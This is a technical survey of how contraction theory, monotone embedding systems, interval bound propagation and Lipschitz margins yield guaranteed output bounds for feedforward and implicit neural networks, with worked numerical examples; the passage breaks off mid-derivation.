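# Contraction theory and embedded systems for bounding the outputs of neural networks

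## Robustness as a question about reachable sets

Contraction theory is a branch of control theory that studies systems whose trajectories approach one another at an exponential rate, so that the starting point soon stops mattering. Since 2021, control engineers, many of them at the University of California, Santa Barbara and the Georgia Institute of Technology, have used it to compute guaranteed bounds on the outputs of neural networks. They treat a network as a dynamical system that settles to an equilibrium. They then build a second system of twice the size, called the embedded network, whose state is a pair of lower and upper bounds on the original network's state. If the original system contracts in a suitable norm, the embedded network also settles to an equilibrium, which is a box containing every output the original network can give for a range of inputs.

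The demand for such boxes comes from a weakness in neural networks. In 2013 and 2014, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a trained classifier give an image a different label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe adversarial examples as the worst case of ordinary noise, which chance rarely produces but a deliberate search can find with little computation. The mathematics is the same with or without an attacker, so anyone who puts a network in a vehicle or a medical device has reason to ask what the worst small disturbance would do.

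### Boxes in, boxes out

The input u is a vector with one number per pixel or sensor reading. An adversarial perturbation can usually change each coordinate by at most ε, so the allowed inputs are all vectors v with u_i − ε ≤ v_i ≤ u_i + ε for every i. Because the limits on each coordinate do not depend on the others, these vectors fill a box, which is a square for two coordinates, a cube for three, and a 784-dimensional cube for a 28-by-28 image. Equivalently, the perturbation has an infinity-norm of at most ε, where the infinity-norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. The lower and upper corners of the box are u̲ = u − ε and ū = u + ε.

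A box can have sides of different lengths. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One input is the distance to an intruder and another is the angle of its approach, so it makes sense to give each input its own interval.

Robustness depends on which outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box U. If f is the map from input to output, the set of these outputs is the reachable set R(U) = {f(u) : u in U}. *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory* (Jafarpour, 2022) frames verification as choosing a set S of safe outputs and checking that R(U) lies inside S. For a steering network, S might be all angles up to 20 degrees. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the largest score, so S is the set of score vectors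 in which the correct class has the largest score.

R(U) is difficult to work with because it can be bent and non-convex, even though U is a box. For networks built from ReLU activations (the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), deciding whether any input in the box changes the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Most methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain R(U) but may be larger. If this set lies inside S, so does R(U), and the proof is complete. If part of it lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose.

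When the over-approximation is itself a box, the rule that produces it is an inclusion function. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2022) requires that the box an inclusion function returns contain f(u) for every u in the input box, and that when the input box is a single point u, the output box be the single point f(u). An inclusion function is tight if no other inclusion function returns a smaller box. The tight inclusion function's lower bound for output i is the minimum of f_i over the input box, and its upper bound is the maximum. Computing these minima and maxima is generally intractable for a deep network.

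Even a tight box can contain points the network never reaches. For example, if f(u) = (u, u) with u between 0 and 1, the reachable set is the diagonal of a square, but the smallest box around it is the whole square, including the corner (0, 1). Boxes cannot express that two outputs move together, and this causes much of the looseness in the bounds that follow.

### A certificate and a failed attack

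The quick way to test robustness is to attack the network by searching the box for an input that changes the label. If the search fails, such an input may still exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They took an image of a handwritten eight, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran a standard attack that follows the gradient of the network's error uphill, with 200 steps from each of ten random starts. The network still labelled the worst image from this attack an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network labelled a two.

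A certificate is a computed proof that no input in the box changes the label. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, because it finds one bad input, while an over-approximation gives an upper bound. On a test set, certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate. It cannot exceed the share that survives an attack, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

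A wide gap between the two numbers does not show which of them is inaccurate. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a formula, but that distance may be tiny. A network trained against attacks may be hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove that it is robust. They also caution that a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so an image that the network confidently misclassifies may still have a valid certificate. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers.

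### The Lipschitz margin test

The cheapest certificate uses a single number. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input: measured in the infinity-norm, the distance between f(u) and f(v) is at most L times the distance between u and v. If no input coordinate moves by more than ε, no score moves by more than Lε. The leading score can fall by Lε at most and its nearest rival can rise by Lε at most, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2Lε. The label is safe whenever

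margin > 2Lε,

where the margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest scores. With scores of 7 and 4 and L = 10, the margin is 3 and the label holds for every ε below 0.15.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to certify large networks and to train them for larger certified regions. The factor is 2 in the infinity-norm and √2 in the Euclidean norm, which limits the fall of one score and the rise of another jointly rather than separately.

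Once L is known, the test takes one evaluation of the network, but computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard. It is easier to multiply the constants of the separate layers. In the infinity-norm, each layer's constant is the largest row sum of the absolute values of its weights. The product is usually far too large, because it allows for the worst case of every layer happening at once.

One can instead design the network so that L is small from the start, but this can limit the radius it can certify. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that for some simple data sets with d binary inputs, such as those defined by a logical AND or OR, no network built from ordinary layers with row sums capped at 1 can certify a radius above 1/(2d). A different classifier, also with L = 1, certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same data. Architectures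 with other kinds of neuron avoid this limit, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls the Lipschitz approach the unquestioned state of the art on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at ε = 8/255.

A Lipschitz constant L bounds the reachable set by a cube of half-width Lε around f(u), with the same width for every output. The tight box always fits inside this cube and can be much narrower for outputs that are less sensitive to the input, so it is worth bounding each output separately.

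### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, does the tracking with interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. Consider a layer x = Φ(Bu + b), where B is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets and Φ applies an activation function such as ReLU to each coordinate. To find the smallest value a neuron can take, look at its weights one by one. An input with a positive weight should be as small as possible, and an input with a negative weight as large as possible. Split B into B⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and B⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The bounds are

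x̲ = Φ(B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū + b)

x̄ = Φ(B⁺ū + B⁻u̲ + b).

The lower bound on a neuron's value before activation uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. The upper bound does the reverse. For a neuron computing 2u₁ − 3u₂ with u₁ in [0, 1] and u₂ in [1, 2], the lower bound is 2·0 − 3·2 = −6 and the upper bound is 2·1 − 3·1 = −1. Since the activation never decreases, applying it to these two bounds gives the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's output.

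Gowal and colleagues write the linear step in an equivalent form that needs fewer multiplications. They pass the midpoint of the box through the layer like an ordinary input and multiply the vector of half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the midpoint becomes 2·0.5 − 3·1.5 = −3.5 and the half-width becomes (2 + 3)·0.5 = 2.5, which again gives the interval from −6 to −1. Computing the bounds this way takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

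For a single layer the rule is tight, meaning that each neuron can actually reach its bounds. Davydov and colleagues prove this by naming the inputs that attain them. A neuron reaches its lower bound at the corner of the input box that takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative, and it reaches its upper bound at the opposite corner. But the input that maximizes one neuron may be different from the input that minimizes another. The layer's box includes that combination of values even if no single input produces it, and the next layer's bounds are computed as if every combination in the box were possible.

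Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs u₁ in [4, 6] and u₂ in [1, 5], hidden neurons x₁ = 2u₁ + 3u₂ and x₂ = u₁ + u₂, and output y = x₁ − x₂, a steering angle that must not exceed 20. The hidden values are always positive, so the ReLU activations don't change them. IBP computes exact intervals for the first layer, x₁ in [11, 27] and x₂ in [5, 11]. It then subtracts the largest x₂ from the smallest x₁, and the smallest x₂ from the largest x₁, which gives y in [0, 22], with an upper bound above the safety limit. But x₁ = 27 requires the inputs (6, 5) and x₂ = 5 requires (4, 1), so the two values cannot occur together. Substituting the formulas gives y = u₁ + 2u₂, whose true range is [6, 16], so the network is safe but IBP cannot prove it.

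Splitting the input box tightens the bound. With u₂ in [1, 3] the same arithmetic gives [2, 16], and with u₂ in [3, 5] it gives [6, 20]. Together these intervals establish the limit of 20. The Lipschitz approach also applies to this example. The centre of the box is (5, 3), where y = 11, and every input in the box is within 2 of the centre in each coordinate. The best Lipschitz constant over the box is 1 + 2 = 3, while multiplying the layers' constants gives (2 + 3)·(1 + 1) = 10.

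| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| True range | [6, 16] |
| Best Lipschitz constant over the box, L = 3 | [5, 17] |
| IBP with u₂ cut in half | [2, 20] |
| IBP | [0, 22] |
| Product of layer constants, L = 10 | [−9, 31] |

IBP's bounds are never looser than those from the product of layer constants, because IBP keeps a separate width for each neuron, while the product keeps only the largest. A good Lipschitz constant for the whole map can still give a tighter bound because it accounts for the cancellation between x₁ and x₂, but, as before, finding one takes a lot of computation.

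The losses compound with depth. If we rotate the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has half-width √2. If we rotate that box by another 45 degrees, the next box has half-width 2, although two such rotations map the original square onto itself. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, call this the wrapping effect, a term from the numerical solution of differential equations, and calculate its size for random rotations in n dimensions. Each layer multiplies the half-width of the computed box by about √(2n/π), whereas the true smallest box grows by that factor only once, regardless of depth. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after ten layers the computed box is about a billion times as wide as the input box, while the true smallest box is about 8 times as wide.

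Their calculation covers random linear layers without activations, and training can change the result considerably. Gowal and colleagues put the IBP bound into the training objective and found that networks adapt until the bound is fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they reduced the share of test images not proven to be correctly classified from 78.22% to 67.96%. They obtained these figures with an exact solver, given ten minutes per image, so the improvement comes from the networks and not from the bound. Melis and colleagues report that tighter relaxations still give worse results in training than the crude IBP bound, and that the leading methods in 2026 combine IBP with attacks. This adaptation has a limit, however. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network classifying just three points, there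 is a true statement about its robustness at those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

Part of the lost precision is easy to avoid, at least at the last layer. Suppose two scores are y₁ = x and y₂ = x − 1, with x in [0, 5]. Their separate intervals are [0, 5] and [−1, 4]. Subtracting the largest y₂ from the smallest y₁ gives a lower bound of 0 − 4 = −4 on the difference, which is too loose to certify that y₁ is larger, even though y₁ − y₂ is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the final linear layer with the comparison of scores and bound the difference directly.

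### Networks without a last layer

Everything so far assumes that layers come in a sequence. An implicit network, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019 under the name deep equilibrium model, has an equation in place of the sequence. In the notation of Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, it is

x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b)

y = Cx + c.

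Here x is the hidden state, B brings in the input, C reads out the output, and b and c are offsets. The new element is the square matrix A, which feeds the hidden state back into itself. Because x then appears on both sides of the equation, evaluating the network requires solving for x. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, such models match the accuracy of conventional ones and use less memory. They also include feedforward networks as a special case, in which x is one long vector containing all the layers and A carries each layer's values to the next. The equation can then be solved by substitution, starting from the input.

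The theory makes one assumption about the activations. For any two different numbers s and t, each activation φ must satisfy

0 ≤ (φ(s) − φ(t)) / (s − t) ≤ 1,

so that the slope between any two points on its graph lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit says that φ never decreases, which is what allowed bounds to pass straight through it above. The upper limit says that φ never enlarges a difference. ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid all qualify. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, does not, because it dips slightly on the negative side.

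An implicit network can also be read as an infinitely deep one. Take a feedforward network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the input afresh:

x^(k+1) = Φ(Ax^(k) + Bu + b).

If the sequence converges as the depth k grows, its limit solves the implicit equation. For example, with one neuron, ReLU activation, A = ½, B = 1, b = 0 and u = 1, the layers starting from 0 produce 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. This limit solves the equation because 2 = ReLU(½·2 + 1).

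The layers may not converge, and a solution may not even exist. With A = 2 in the same example, the equation x = Φ(2x + 1) has no solution. With A = −2 it has exactly one, x = 1/3, but the layers starting from 0 alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A network is well-posed if it has exactly one solution for every input, and a condition on A published in 2021 guarantees this.

Infinite depth is a serious obstacle for IBP. In a feedforward network, IBP applies its rule once per layer and stops at the output, but an implicit network has no last layer. Stopping after 50 passes bounds the output of a 50-layer network with tied weights, which is a different function from the one defined by the equilibrium. The bound would be valid for the implicit network if the starting box already contained every equilibrium, but such a box is what the computation is meant to find. If the passes continue indefinitely,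 the boxes may converge or may grow with each pass, as they do under repeated rotation. Davydov and colleagues note that IBP iterations for implicit networks converge only under strong conditions, which restrict what the network can represent. The example with A = −2 shows that the passes can fail to converge even for a single input, without any box, in a network whose equilibrium is well defined.

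## Before 2021: contraction and monotone embeddings in control theory

In the one-neuron network with A = −2, the layers never settle at the equilibrium because each step overshoots. The overshooting disappears if the state moves towards the layer's output continuously, according to the differential equation

dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b).

The state stops moving exactly where x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b), so this system has the same equilibria as the network. In the one-neuron example, a state starting from 0 has velocity 1 − 3x and settles at 1/3.

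Control theorists had developed tools for such systems long before implicit networks existed. Contraction theory gives conditions under which all trajectories converge to the same equilibrium, and the theory of monotone systems gives boxes that contain the trajectories as they converge. Both deal with a general system dx/dt = F(x), where the state x has n coordinates and F(x) is its velocity.

### The matrix measure

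Take first a linear system dx/dt = Ax, where A is any square matrix. After a short time h, the state has moved from x to approximately (I + hA)x, where I is the identity matrix. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the state has grown by a factor of at most ‖I + hA‖. The matrix measure, or logarithmic norm, is the initial growth rate of this factor:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1) / h, as h falls to 0.

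If μ(A) = −3, every state shrinks at a rate of at least 3. The norm ‖A‖ does not show this, because it measures the state's speed regardless of direction. For example, if A is the number −3, then ‖A‖ = 3 but μ(A) = −3.

Every vector norm has its own matrix measure. The weighted infinity-norm divides each coordinate by a positive weight η_i and takes the largest absolute value, ‖x‖ = max_i |x_i|/η_i. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, give the corresponding matrix norm and measure:

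‖A‖ = max_i Σ_j |a_ij| η_j/η_i

μ(A) = max_i ( a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| η_j/η_i ).

The two formulas differ only on the diagonal, where the measure keeps the sign of a_ii. Applying the first formula to I + hA shows why. The diagonal entries 1 + h·a_ii are positive when h is small, so taking absolute values does not change them. Row i then adds up to 1 + h(a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| η_j/η_i). Subtracting 1 and dividing by h gives the second formula.

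For example, let A have the rows (−4, 1) and (−2, −5), with both weights equal to 1. The norm is the larger of 4 + 1 and 2 + 5, which is 7. The measure is the larger of −4 + 1 and −5 + 2, which is −3. The eigenvalues of A have real part −4.5, so trajectories decay at a rate of 4.5 in the long run. The measure guarantees a rate of only 3, but it does so from the first instant. With other matrices, a good choice of η can make a positive measure negative, which matters for the 2021 results on implicit networks.

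Dahlquist and Lozinskii studied the matrix measure in 1958 in connection with numerical methods for differential equations. Desoer and Haneda collected its properties in 1972. One of these properties, which is essential below, is that the measure of a sum is at most the sum of the measures, so the measure of an average is at most the average of the measures.

### From the measure to a rate of convergence

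For a nonlinear system, the Jacobian DF(x) takes the place of A. Its (i, j) entry is ∂F_i/∂x_j, the sensitivity of the ith velocity to the jth coordinate. Suppose that, for some c > 0, μ(DF(x)) ≤ −c at every state x.

Let x(t) and z(t) be two trajectories, and let v = x − z be their difference. By the mean value theorem, dv/dt = Jv, where J is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from z to x. Since the measure of an average is at most the average of the measures, μ(J) ≤ −c as well. By the definition of the measure, ‖v‖ then changes at a rate of at most −c‖v‖, and integrating this inequality gives

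‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct) ‖x(0) − z(0)‖.

A system with this property is contracting at rate c. If F does not change with time, a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory approaches it at rate c or faster.

The one-neuron system from the start of this section has F(x) = −x + ReLU(1 − 2x). The slope of F is −3 for x below 1/2 and −1 above, so the system contracts at rate 1. The Lipschitz constant of F is 3, but this alone is no evidence of convergence, since F(x) = 3x has the same constant and its trajectories diverge. The one-sided Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on μ(DF(x)) over all states, is more useful because it limits how fast two trajectories can separate. When it is negative, they must approach each other.

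Contraction also limits how far the equilibrium moves when the input changes. Suppose that F changes by at most ℓ per unit of change in the input u. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues state in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that the equilibrium then has Lipschitz constant ℓ/c as a function of u. In the one-neuron example, ℓ = 1 and c = 1, so the bound is 1. The equilibrium there is u/3 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it moves by at most 1/3 per unit of change in u.

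Bullo and colleagues trace contraction theory from Banach's fixed-point theorem through the stability results of Demidovich and Krasovskii to Lohmiller and Slotine, who introduced it to control engineering in 1998. Lohmiller and Slotine, like most of their successors, worked with Euclidean norms. The infinity-norm is harder to work with because it is not differentiable where two coordinates tie for the largest absolute value.

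Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, dealt with the corners by using one-sided derivatives. They proved that the condition on the Jacobian is necessary as well as sufficient in any norm: if all pairs of trajectories converge at rate c in the sense of the inequality above, then μ(DF(x)) ≤ −c everywhere. They also derived an equivalent test that needs no Jacobian. In the infinity-norm, one takes two states x and z, finds the coordinate i in which they are farthest apart relative to η_i, and checks that

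(x_i − z_i)(F_i(x) − F_i(z)) ≤ −c (x_i − z_i)².

If several coordinates tie, the inequality must hold for each of them. In coordinates where the states are closer together, they can be moving apart at that moment without affecting the norm. The test uses no derivatives, so it also covers functions with kinks, such as ReLU.

### Systems that preserve order

For vectors x and z, x ≤ z means that every coordinate of x is at most the corresponding coordinate of z. A system is monotone if any two trajectories that start with x(0) ≤ z(0) satisfy x(t) ≤ z(t) at all later times. Monotone systems are easy to bound. Every state in a starting box lies between the box's lower and upper corners, so every trajectory from the box stays between the two trajectories that start at those corners.

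The Kamke condition makes it possible to recognise a monotone system from F alone, without solving the differential equation. It requires, for every coordinate i, that

if x ≤ z and x_i = z_i, then F_i(x) ≤ F_i(z).

For the order to break, some coordinate of the lower trajectory must first draw level with the upper one. At that moment x_i = z_i, while the other coordinates are still in order. The condition then ensures that x_i moves no faster than z_i, so it cannot overtake. (A standard perturbation argument covers the case of equal velocities.)

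If F is differentiable, the condition is equivalent to ∂F_i/∂x_j ≥ 0 for every i ≠ j. The diagonal entries can have either sign. For example, if two tanks drain into each other, raising the level in one increases the inflow to the other, so the off-diagonal entries are positive. A fuller tank drains faster, so the diagonal entries are negative. Its level still cannot fall below that of a less full copy of the same tank, because the two would drain equally fast once their levels were equal.

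A matrix is Metzler if it has no negative off-diagonal entries, and the system dx/dt = Ax is monotone exactly when A is Metzler. The matrix with rows (−4, 1) and (−2, −5) is not Metzler because of the −2, which means that raising x₁ slows the growth of x₂. Neural networks are not monotone for the same reason whenever one neuron inhibits another.

### Two copies instead of one

A non-monotone system can be part of a larger monotone one. *Non-monotone systems decomposable into monotone systems with negative feedback* (Enciso, Smith and Sontag, 2005) credits this fact to Gouzé and Cosner and uses it to study a model of gene regulation. The model has n substances, and each drives production of the next, except the last, which suppresses production of the first. Substance j decays at rate α_j. The first equation is dx₁/dt = g(x_n) − α₁x₁, where g is decreasing, so the system is not monotone.

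They ran two copies of the model side by side and exchanged the suppressing signals. With x̲ for one copy and x̄ for the other, the first equations become

dx̲₁/dt = g(x̄_n) − α₁x̲₁

dx̄₁/dt = g(x̲_n) − α₁x̄₁.

If the copies start at the corners of a suitable box, the lower copy rises, the upper copy falls, and each converges to a limit. Every trajectory of the original model that starts in the box lies between them. If the two limits coincide, all these trajectories converge to that shared limit. Enciso and colleagues proved that this happens when the steepest slope of g, over the range of levels the last substance can reach, is less than the product α₁α₂⋯α_n. They used the box only to prove convergence.

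To verify discrete-time systems, Coogan and Arcak divided the state space into boxes and determined which boxes the system could reach from each one. Some earlier methods needed a number of evaluations that grew exponentially with the dimension. In 2015, their paper *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* showed that two evaluations are enough in any dimension, given a decomposition function, which separates the increasing from the decreasing influences. In one example, the next value of the first coordinate is 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5w², with x₁ in [0.6, 1], x₂ in [0.3, 1] and a disturbance w in [0, 0.3]. Combining the smallest x₁ and w with the largest x₂ gives a lower bound of 2, and the opposite combination gives an upper bound of 5.423. Coogan and Arcak used the method to design a signalling strategy for a road network.

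Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, a tutorial from 2020, sets out the version for continuous time. A decomposition function d(x, x̂) has two vector arguments and satisfies three conditions:

- d(x, x) = F(x) for every x;
- d_i does not decrease when x_j increases, for every j ≠ i;
- d_i does not increase when any x̂_j increases.

It defines an embedding system with 2n coordinates:

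dx̲/dt = d(x̲, x̄)

dx̄/dt = d(x̄, x̲).

For a linear system, splitting the matrix gives a decomposition function immediately. Let ⌈A⌉ be the Metzler part of A, which keeps the whole diagonal and the non-negative off-diagonal entries, and let ⌊A⌋ = A − ⌈A⌉ hold the negative off-diagonal entries. Then d(x, x̂) = ⌈A⌉x + ⌊A⌋x̂, and the embedding system is

dx̲/dt = ⌈A⌉x̲ + ⌊A⌋x̄

dx̄/dt = ⌈A⌉x̄ + ⌊A⌋x̲.

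For the matrix with rows (−4, 1) and (−2, −5), only the −2 multiplies the opposite bound. The lower bounds obey dx̲₁/dt = −4x̲₁ + x̲₂ and dx̲₂/dt = −2x̄₁ − 5x̲₂, and the upper bounds obey the same equations with upper and lower exchanged. Starting from the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the solution is x̄₁ = x̄₂ = e^(−3t) and x̲₁ = x̲₂ = −e^(−3t). At t = 0.5 this box has half-width 0.223, while the smallest box containing the reachable set has half-width 0.157.

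If the system also has an input, dx/dt = Ax + Bu with u between u̲ and ū, the lower equation gains the term B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū and the upper equation gains B⁺ū + B⁻u̲. B⁺ contains the positive entries of B and B⁻ the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere, as in interval bound propagation. The bounds hold even if the input varies over time within its box.

A single trajectory of the embedding system is enough to bound every trajectory of the original system that starts in the box. The proof shows that if one box starts inside another, it stays inside. The inner box's lower bounds start no lower than the outer box's, and its upper bounds start no higher. If the two boxes share the same value of x̲_i at some moment, the conditions on d ensure that the inner box's x̲_i rises at least as fast as the outer one's, so it cannot fall below it. The same argument with signs reversed applies to the upper bounds.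 This comparison of rates when two bounds are equal is the Kamke condition for the 2n coordinates (x̲, −x̄).

A single state x(0) is a box of zero width. When the lower and upper bounds are equal, the embedding system is two identical copies of the original, because d(x, x) = F(x), so the zero-width box follows the trajectory x(t). It starts inside the box from x̲(0) to x̄(0), so it stays inside as both boxes evolve, and x̲(t) ≤ x(t) ≤ x̄(t) at all later times. Computing these bounds takes one simulation with 2n coordinates. Following every corner of the starting box would take 2ⁿ simulations, and for a nonlinear system even those would not guarantee bounds on trajectories that start between the corners.

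### Why a coordinate keeps its own bound

The term −4x₁ decreases as x₁ increases. Interval bound propagation would therefore use the upper bound x̄₁ when computing the lower bound, but the embedding system uses x̲₁. The reason is geometric. In continuous time, a lower bound x̲_i fails only if it rises past a trajectory, and in the next instant it can pass only trajectories that are already touching it. These lie on the face of the box where x_i = x̲_i. On that face the ith coordinate has a single value, while the others range over their intervals. It is enough for the lower bound to move no faster than the slowest point on the face:

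d_i(x̲, x̄) = the minimum of F_i(z) over all z in the box with z_i = x̲_i.

The upper bound uses the maximum over the opposite face. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) proves that this rule always gives a decomposition function and that no other decomposition function gives smaller boxes. The proof covers essentially every system whose velocity is locally Lipschitz.

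Exchanging the diagonal terms as well would still produce valid bounds, but usually useless ones. For example, if dx/dt = −x and x starts in [−1, 1], keeping each bound in its own equation gives the exact interval [−e^(−t), e^(−t)]. Exchanging the bounds gives dx̲/dt = −x̄ and dx̄/dt = −x̲, and the interval grows to [−e^t, e^t] even though every trajectory converges to 0.

In discrete time, the lower and upper bounds must be exchanged for negative diagonal entries too. When a system jumps from x to Ax, a state from anywhere in the box can land at the edge of the new box, so the minimum has to range over the whole box and not only one face. Coogan's discrete-time rule for linear systems therefore splits all of A by sign, including the diagonal, as interval bound propagation does. The discrete-time and continuous-time rules agree for small steps. A step of length h along dx/dt = Ax multiplies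 the state by I + hA, whose diagonal entries 1 + h·a_ii are positive when h is small, so the discrete-time rule doesn't exchange their bounds either. The matrix measure keeps the sign of a_ii for the same reason.

For nonlinear systems, the minimum over a face may be hard to compute. Coogan's example is dx₁/dt = x₂² + 2 and dx₂/dt = x₁. If x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the velocity of x₁ is between 2 and 2.25, and the tight decomposition function gives exactly these limits. A general method that takes less computation needs only upper or lower bounds on the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian. Applied over the region where both coordinates are between −5 and 5, it gives limits of −7.75 and 12.25 for the same velocity. The tight function has a formula in three pieces here, but in general the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable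 Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, argue that because embeddings exist, studying only monotone systems loses little generality. Embeddings do allow other systems to be represented this way, but how useful the boxes are depends on whether the decomposition function is both easy to compute and reasonably tight.

### Why contraction in the infinity-norm suits boxes

The unit ball of a norm, the set of vectors with norm at most 1, is round in the Euclidean norm and is the box |x_i| ≤ η_i in the weighted infinity-norm. Contraction at rate c in the weighted infinity-norm therefore bounds trajectories by boxes. If all starting states are within distance r of a central state, then at time t all trajectories lie in a box around the central trajectory with half-widths r·e^(−ct)·η_i.

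For a linear system, the embedding contracts at the same guaranteed rate as the original system. The formula for μ uses only the diagonal entries and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, and moving a negative off-diagonal entry to the other copy changes neither. The matrix of the embedding system, with each weight η_i used twice, therefore has the same measure as A. The lower and upper bounds must approach the central trajectory at rate c, so the embedding's box always lies inside the box from the contraction estimate.

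It can be considerably smaller. Start the same example with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ = 0. The contraction estimate uses only the largest starting distance, which is 1, while the embedding keeps a separate width for each coordinate. By symmetry, all the intervals at t = 0.5 are centred on 0:

| Method | Half-width of x₁ | Half-width of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible box | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| Embedding system | 0.165 | 0.116 |
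| Contraction estimate, c = 3 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Embedding with the diagonal exchanged | 9.7 | 10.4 |

A system that contracts in the Euclidean norm can have an embedding that does not contract. Consider ẋ = Ax, where A has the rows (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). Its trajectories spiral inwards, and the measure of A in the Euclidean norm is −1. In the infinity-norm with equal weights the measure is −1 + 2 = 1, and no other weights give a smaller value. Starting from a square centred on 0, the embedding's box grows like e^t while the true reachable set shrinks to a point. In the first instant, the smallest box around the true reachable set grows too, because the square's corners rotate outwards faster than they move in. After that, the growth of the embedding's box comes from the continuous-time wrapping effect.

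The infinity-norm condition is also easier to check. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2025), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, test it with linear programs or, in simpler cases, with the eigenvalues of a Metzler matrix. Standard Euclidean-type methods require linear matrix inequalities, whose computational demands grow faster with the number of neurons.

A contracting embedding has a single equilibrium, which is itself a box. Suppose that dx/dt = Ax + u, where A has rows (−4, 1) and (−2, −5) and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The embedding converges to the box [−1/3, 1/3] × [−1/3, 1/3] from any starting box. The smallest box containing the equilibria for all constant inputs has half-widths of 3/11, or about 0.27, so the guaranteed box is about a fifth wider than necessary.

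Coogan's tutorial gives a corresponding result for nonlinear systems. If the embedding has an equilibrium box that attracts all its trajectories, then every trajectory of the original system approaches that box, and any that enters it stays inside. In one example with two states and a disturbance anywhere between −2 and 2, the box is [−1.37, 1.37] × [−1.95, 1.95]. Coogan had to find this equilibrium and verify its stability for that system. For a linear system, a negative measure of A in a weighted infinity-norm guarantees that the equilibrium exists and is stable. In December 2021, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues extended this guarantee to implicit neural networks.

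## 2021: a weighted infinity-norm condition for implicit networks

Before anyone can bound a network's output, the output has to exist, so the first result of 2021 concerns the network itself. Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the network is well-posed whenever

μ(A) < 1

in the infinity-norm for some choice of positive weights η. They gave the name NEMON (Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Network) to networks trained under this condition. Written out, it requires of every neuron i that

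a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| η_j/η_i < 1.

With equal weights, the total strength of the connections from other neurons into neuron i must be below 1 − a_ii. Jafarpour and colleagues call −a_ii the neuron's self-attenuation. A neuron that strongly inhibits itself can therefore have strong connections from the others.

For a single ReLU neuron, x = ReLU(ax + b), the condition is a < 1, which can hardly be improved. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues show in *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) that when a > 1, the equation has two solutions if b is negative and none if b is positive.

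The proof uses the system dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b), whose equilibria are the network's solutions. Let v be the difference between two trajectories. Between any two points, the graph of each activation has a slope s_i from 0 to 1, so

dv_i/dt = −v_i + s_i (Av)_i.

In matrix form, v changes at the rate (−I + SA)v, where S has the slopes on its diagonal. Write r_i for the left-hand side of the condition on neuron i. Row i of −I + SA then contributes −1 + s_i r_i to the matrix measure. If r_i is positive, the worst case is s_i = 1. If r_i is negative, the worst case is s_i = 0, which leaves −1. The system therefore contracts at rate

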